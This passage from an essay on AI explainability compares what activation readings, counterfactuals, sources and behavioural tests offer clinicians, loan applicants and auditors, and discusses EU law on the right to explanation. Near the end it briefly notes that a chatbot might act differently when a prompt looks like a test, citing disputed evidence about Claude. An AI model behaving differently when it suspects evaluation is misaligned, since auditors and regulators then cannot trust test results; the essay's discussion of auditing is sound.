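It is also unclear how far the result carries over to experts. Accuracy was higher with both arguments than with the answer alone (64.0% versus 47.4%) on questions participants thought they might solve with more time, but lower (61.5% versus 80.0%) on questions they said they already knew. The second comparison probably rests on few judgements, since the questions were chosen to be too hard. Still, a radiologist looking at an ordinary scan is more like someone who already knows the answer, so two-sided arguments may help her most on unusual cases. In the review of medical imaging studies, the two explanation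 designs that made clinicians' decisions safer also had them compare alternatives.

If the clinician uses a language model, for example to look up a drug interaction, sources are probably the best thing to add to its answers. In the experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources. A source helps only if she opens it, which may be why *PaperTrail*'s display linking claims to evidence lowered trust without changing reliance. For a chest X-ray, the source is the scan itself, and a tool that enlarges the lung edge may help her more than one that describes the network.

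### A person refused a loan

The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, whether it had its facts right, and what would change the result. A counterfactual explanation tells her, in terms she knows, that the lender would have approved the loan if her income had been above $40,000 instead of $37,000. An explanation based on activations would serve her poorly, because she can't check what the activation h₂ stands for, and a probe that finds her postcode in the model would mislead her if the model never uses it.

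In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactuals include any evaluation with users. In their own study, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with help from a model. One group saw no explanation and another saw SHAP scores for each feature. The other two saw counterfactuals showing what would have to change for the model to value the house €50,000 lower, either as single values (such as a living area of 95 square metres) or as ranges (such as 90 to 100).

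In the first part, participants saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price. Only the group that saw ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. In the second part, participants predicted the model's output for new houses, and no group did significantly better than any other. In the last part, they chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves for each of 30 houses. When they could see all ten features of the house, the group that had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. When three features were hidden, the explanations made no significant difference, and people in every group chose the model more than half the time.

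Ranges beat having no explanation but didn't differ significantly from single values, so the results don't fully support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations. The extra reliance was probably useful, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. The study doesn't show whether it was warranted, because the researchers used one model throughout and, as they acknowledge, couldn't see whether people would have relied less on a worse one.

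None of the participants was trying to overturn a decision, so the study is only indirect evidence about loan applicants. Ranges may still help them. An applicant who learns that $40,001 would have been enough may aim for exactly that amount and fall short if the model changes slightly, while a range gives her a safer target.

A counterfactual can also be true but incomplete. Suppose the lender uses whichever is larger, income or savings, and the applicant has $37,000 in income and $30,000 in savings. Raising either above $40,000 would get her the loan. If the lender mentions only income, she may not realize that adding money from a relative to her savings would have been enough. The lender should give her several options, leave out changes she can't make, and show her the data it used in case some of it is wrong.

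### An auditor

An auditor needs to know whether the model treats people acceptably across all the cases it will handle, and whether the vendor's claims about it are true. Explanations of a few decisions can't establish either, especially if the vendor picked them. It is usually best to start by testing the model's behaviour. The auditor can submit applications that differ only in postcode, compare error rates between groups, and test the model on cases the vendor hasn't seen.

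In the loan example, this would show both that postcode does not change any decisions and that the lender approves far more northern applicants than southern ones. Reading the model's activations cannot settle whether a gap that comes from income is acceptable, because that is a legal and moral question.

Access to activations lets the auditor test claims about what happens inside the model, for example that a chatbot's replies don't depend on its guess about the user's wealth. The auditor should choose the inputs and how much to change the activations, and compare the results with those of random changes. If a tool finds no problem, that is only weak evidence that there is none. To learn how weak, the auditor could have a third party plant a known fault in a copy of the model and see whether the vendor's tool finds it.

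Vendors have little reason to offer this access voluntarily, but some European auditors can now get it by order. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, added Article 75a to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The article lets the AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain AI systems, order companies to provide access to their systems and explanations of them. The office can also appoint independent auditors. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in its group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. A support chatbot run by its model's developer could be covered. The first category excludes AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and some systems from financial institutions, so national authorities would normally supervise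 the X-ray classifier and the loan model.

The article doesn't specify what a good explanation contains. An official who asked for one could receive pages of fluent descriptions of activations, so it would be sensible to ask for the results of intervention tests as well.

| Person | What they need to know | What activations can offer | What usually serves better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What causes this fault, and what would fix it | Leads she hadn't thought of, which she can test | Sorting errors by group, if she already suspects a cause |
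| Clinician | Whether to accept this output for this patient | A place to look, or a warning that the score has the wrong basis | The model's record on similar patients, sources she can check, perhaps arguments on both sides |
| Refused applicant | Why, whether the facts were right, and what would change the result | Very little directly | Several counterfactuals and the data the lender used |
| Auditor | Whether the model is acceptable across many cases, and whether the vendor's claims are true | A test of specific claims about the model's internals | Behavioural tests on cases the auditor chose, then interventions |

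### What European law asks for

The refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. If the decision was based solely on automated processing and significantly affects her, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much information this required.

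The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) gives the fullest answer so far. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good. An expert appointed by that court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated with the same rule.

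The Court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court linked the right to an explanation to her right to contest the decision, which she can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

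It also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Companies can't avoid the duty to explain by splitting the work between a scoring agency and a lender. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Companies also can't avoid the duty by declaring the method a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must go to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

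The judgment doesn't discuss activations, but under its reasoning raw readings seem unlikely to comply. A list of 1,024 activations is no more intelligible than a formula. A probe reading shows that the model's activations contain her postcode, but not whether the company used it, and she is entitled to know which data the company used. A written description of the activations would be easier to read, but the words "actually applied" in effect mean that an explanation must be faithful, so a description in which most claims lack support would be hard to defend. The lender could use activations internally to check that its explanation is true, but the explanation it sends her would still be about her income and savings.

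Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a second right. A person can ask the deployer, which is the organization using the AI system, such as a bank, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for that decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and one category in that list is exempt. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

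The law firm COBALT gives creditworthiness assessment as an example of an Annex III system and places medical devices under Annex I. A patient whose scan was analysed by a classifier regulated only as a medical device would therefore have no claim under Article 86.

It is less clear whether the loan applicant can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, which sets the dates, doesn't list it among the postponed provisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also states that provisions the Omnibus didn't postpone keep their original dates. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

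However, the right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. A bank could therefore argue that it doesn't have to give an explanation under Article 86 until 2 December 2027. An applicant could reply that legislators postponed the companies' obligations but not her right. Until a court or regulator settles this, she would do better to rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

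Activation readings fit Article 86 even less well than they fit the GDPR. If a bank employee saw the model's score before refusing a loan, the applicant is entitled to know what part the score played. The model's activations contain no information about how much weight the employee gave the score. If the bank rents the model from a vendor, it may not have access to the activations either.

### Should verified performance replace explanation?

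Afroogh and colleagues argue that explaining black boxes to users was the wrong goal. They propose that qualified experts test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that perform well enough. Users would rely on a system because of its record, whether or not they understood it. Regulators already approve drugs partly on their trial results, sometimes before anyone knows exactly how the drugs work.

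Their case rests partly on how explanations are made after the fact, using a second, simpler model or estimates of which variables matter. They argue that if such an explanation matched the original model completely, the original would be understandable and wouldn't need a separate explanation. If it doesn't match completely, it is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. They also cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems, most of which gave shallow explanations that did little to help people make sense of the AI.

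In user studies, explanations have often made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Many of the explanations that helped did so by making an answer easier to check. Comparing results across groups of patients, which is a form of verification, revealed how badly a pneumothorax classifier performed on patients without chest drains.

An explanation can be incomplete without being false, which weakens the dilemma. "Your postcode made no difference, but an income above $40,000 would have" leaves out nearly everything about a large model, but the lender can test both claims. Afroogh and colleagues criticize only explanations meant to build users' trust. They still see a role for technical analysis of models, which includes much of the work on activations, so the disagreement is mainly about what to show users.

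Verification can miss a classifier's failures on a group that nobody thought to test, even when its average performance is excellent. An explanation may prompt someone to test that group. The doctor-and-nurse classifier did well on pictures like those it was trained on, and heatmaps helped show that it was relying on hair. Chatbots are even harder to certify, because no list of test questions covers everything people will ask them. A chatbot might also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it sometimes represented prompts as possible tests, though the evidence is disputed.

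For a clinician using a well-tested classifier, knowing that it has a good record on similar patients is probably more useful than any current explanation. A good record is a much weaker substitute for an explanation when an applicant has been refused a loan. Knowing that the model is right about 95% of applicants doesn't help her find out whether it was wrong about her. The lender can't easily find out either, because it learns whether people repay only when it lends to them. If it was wrong to refuse her, its records won't show the mistake.
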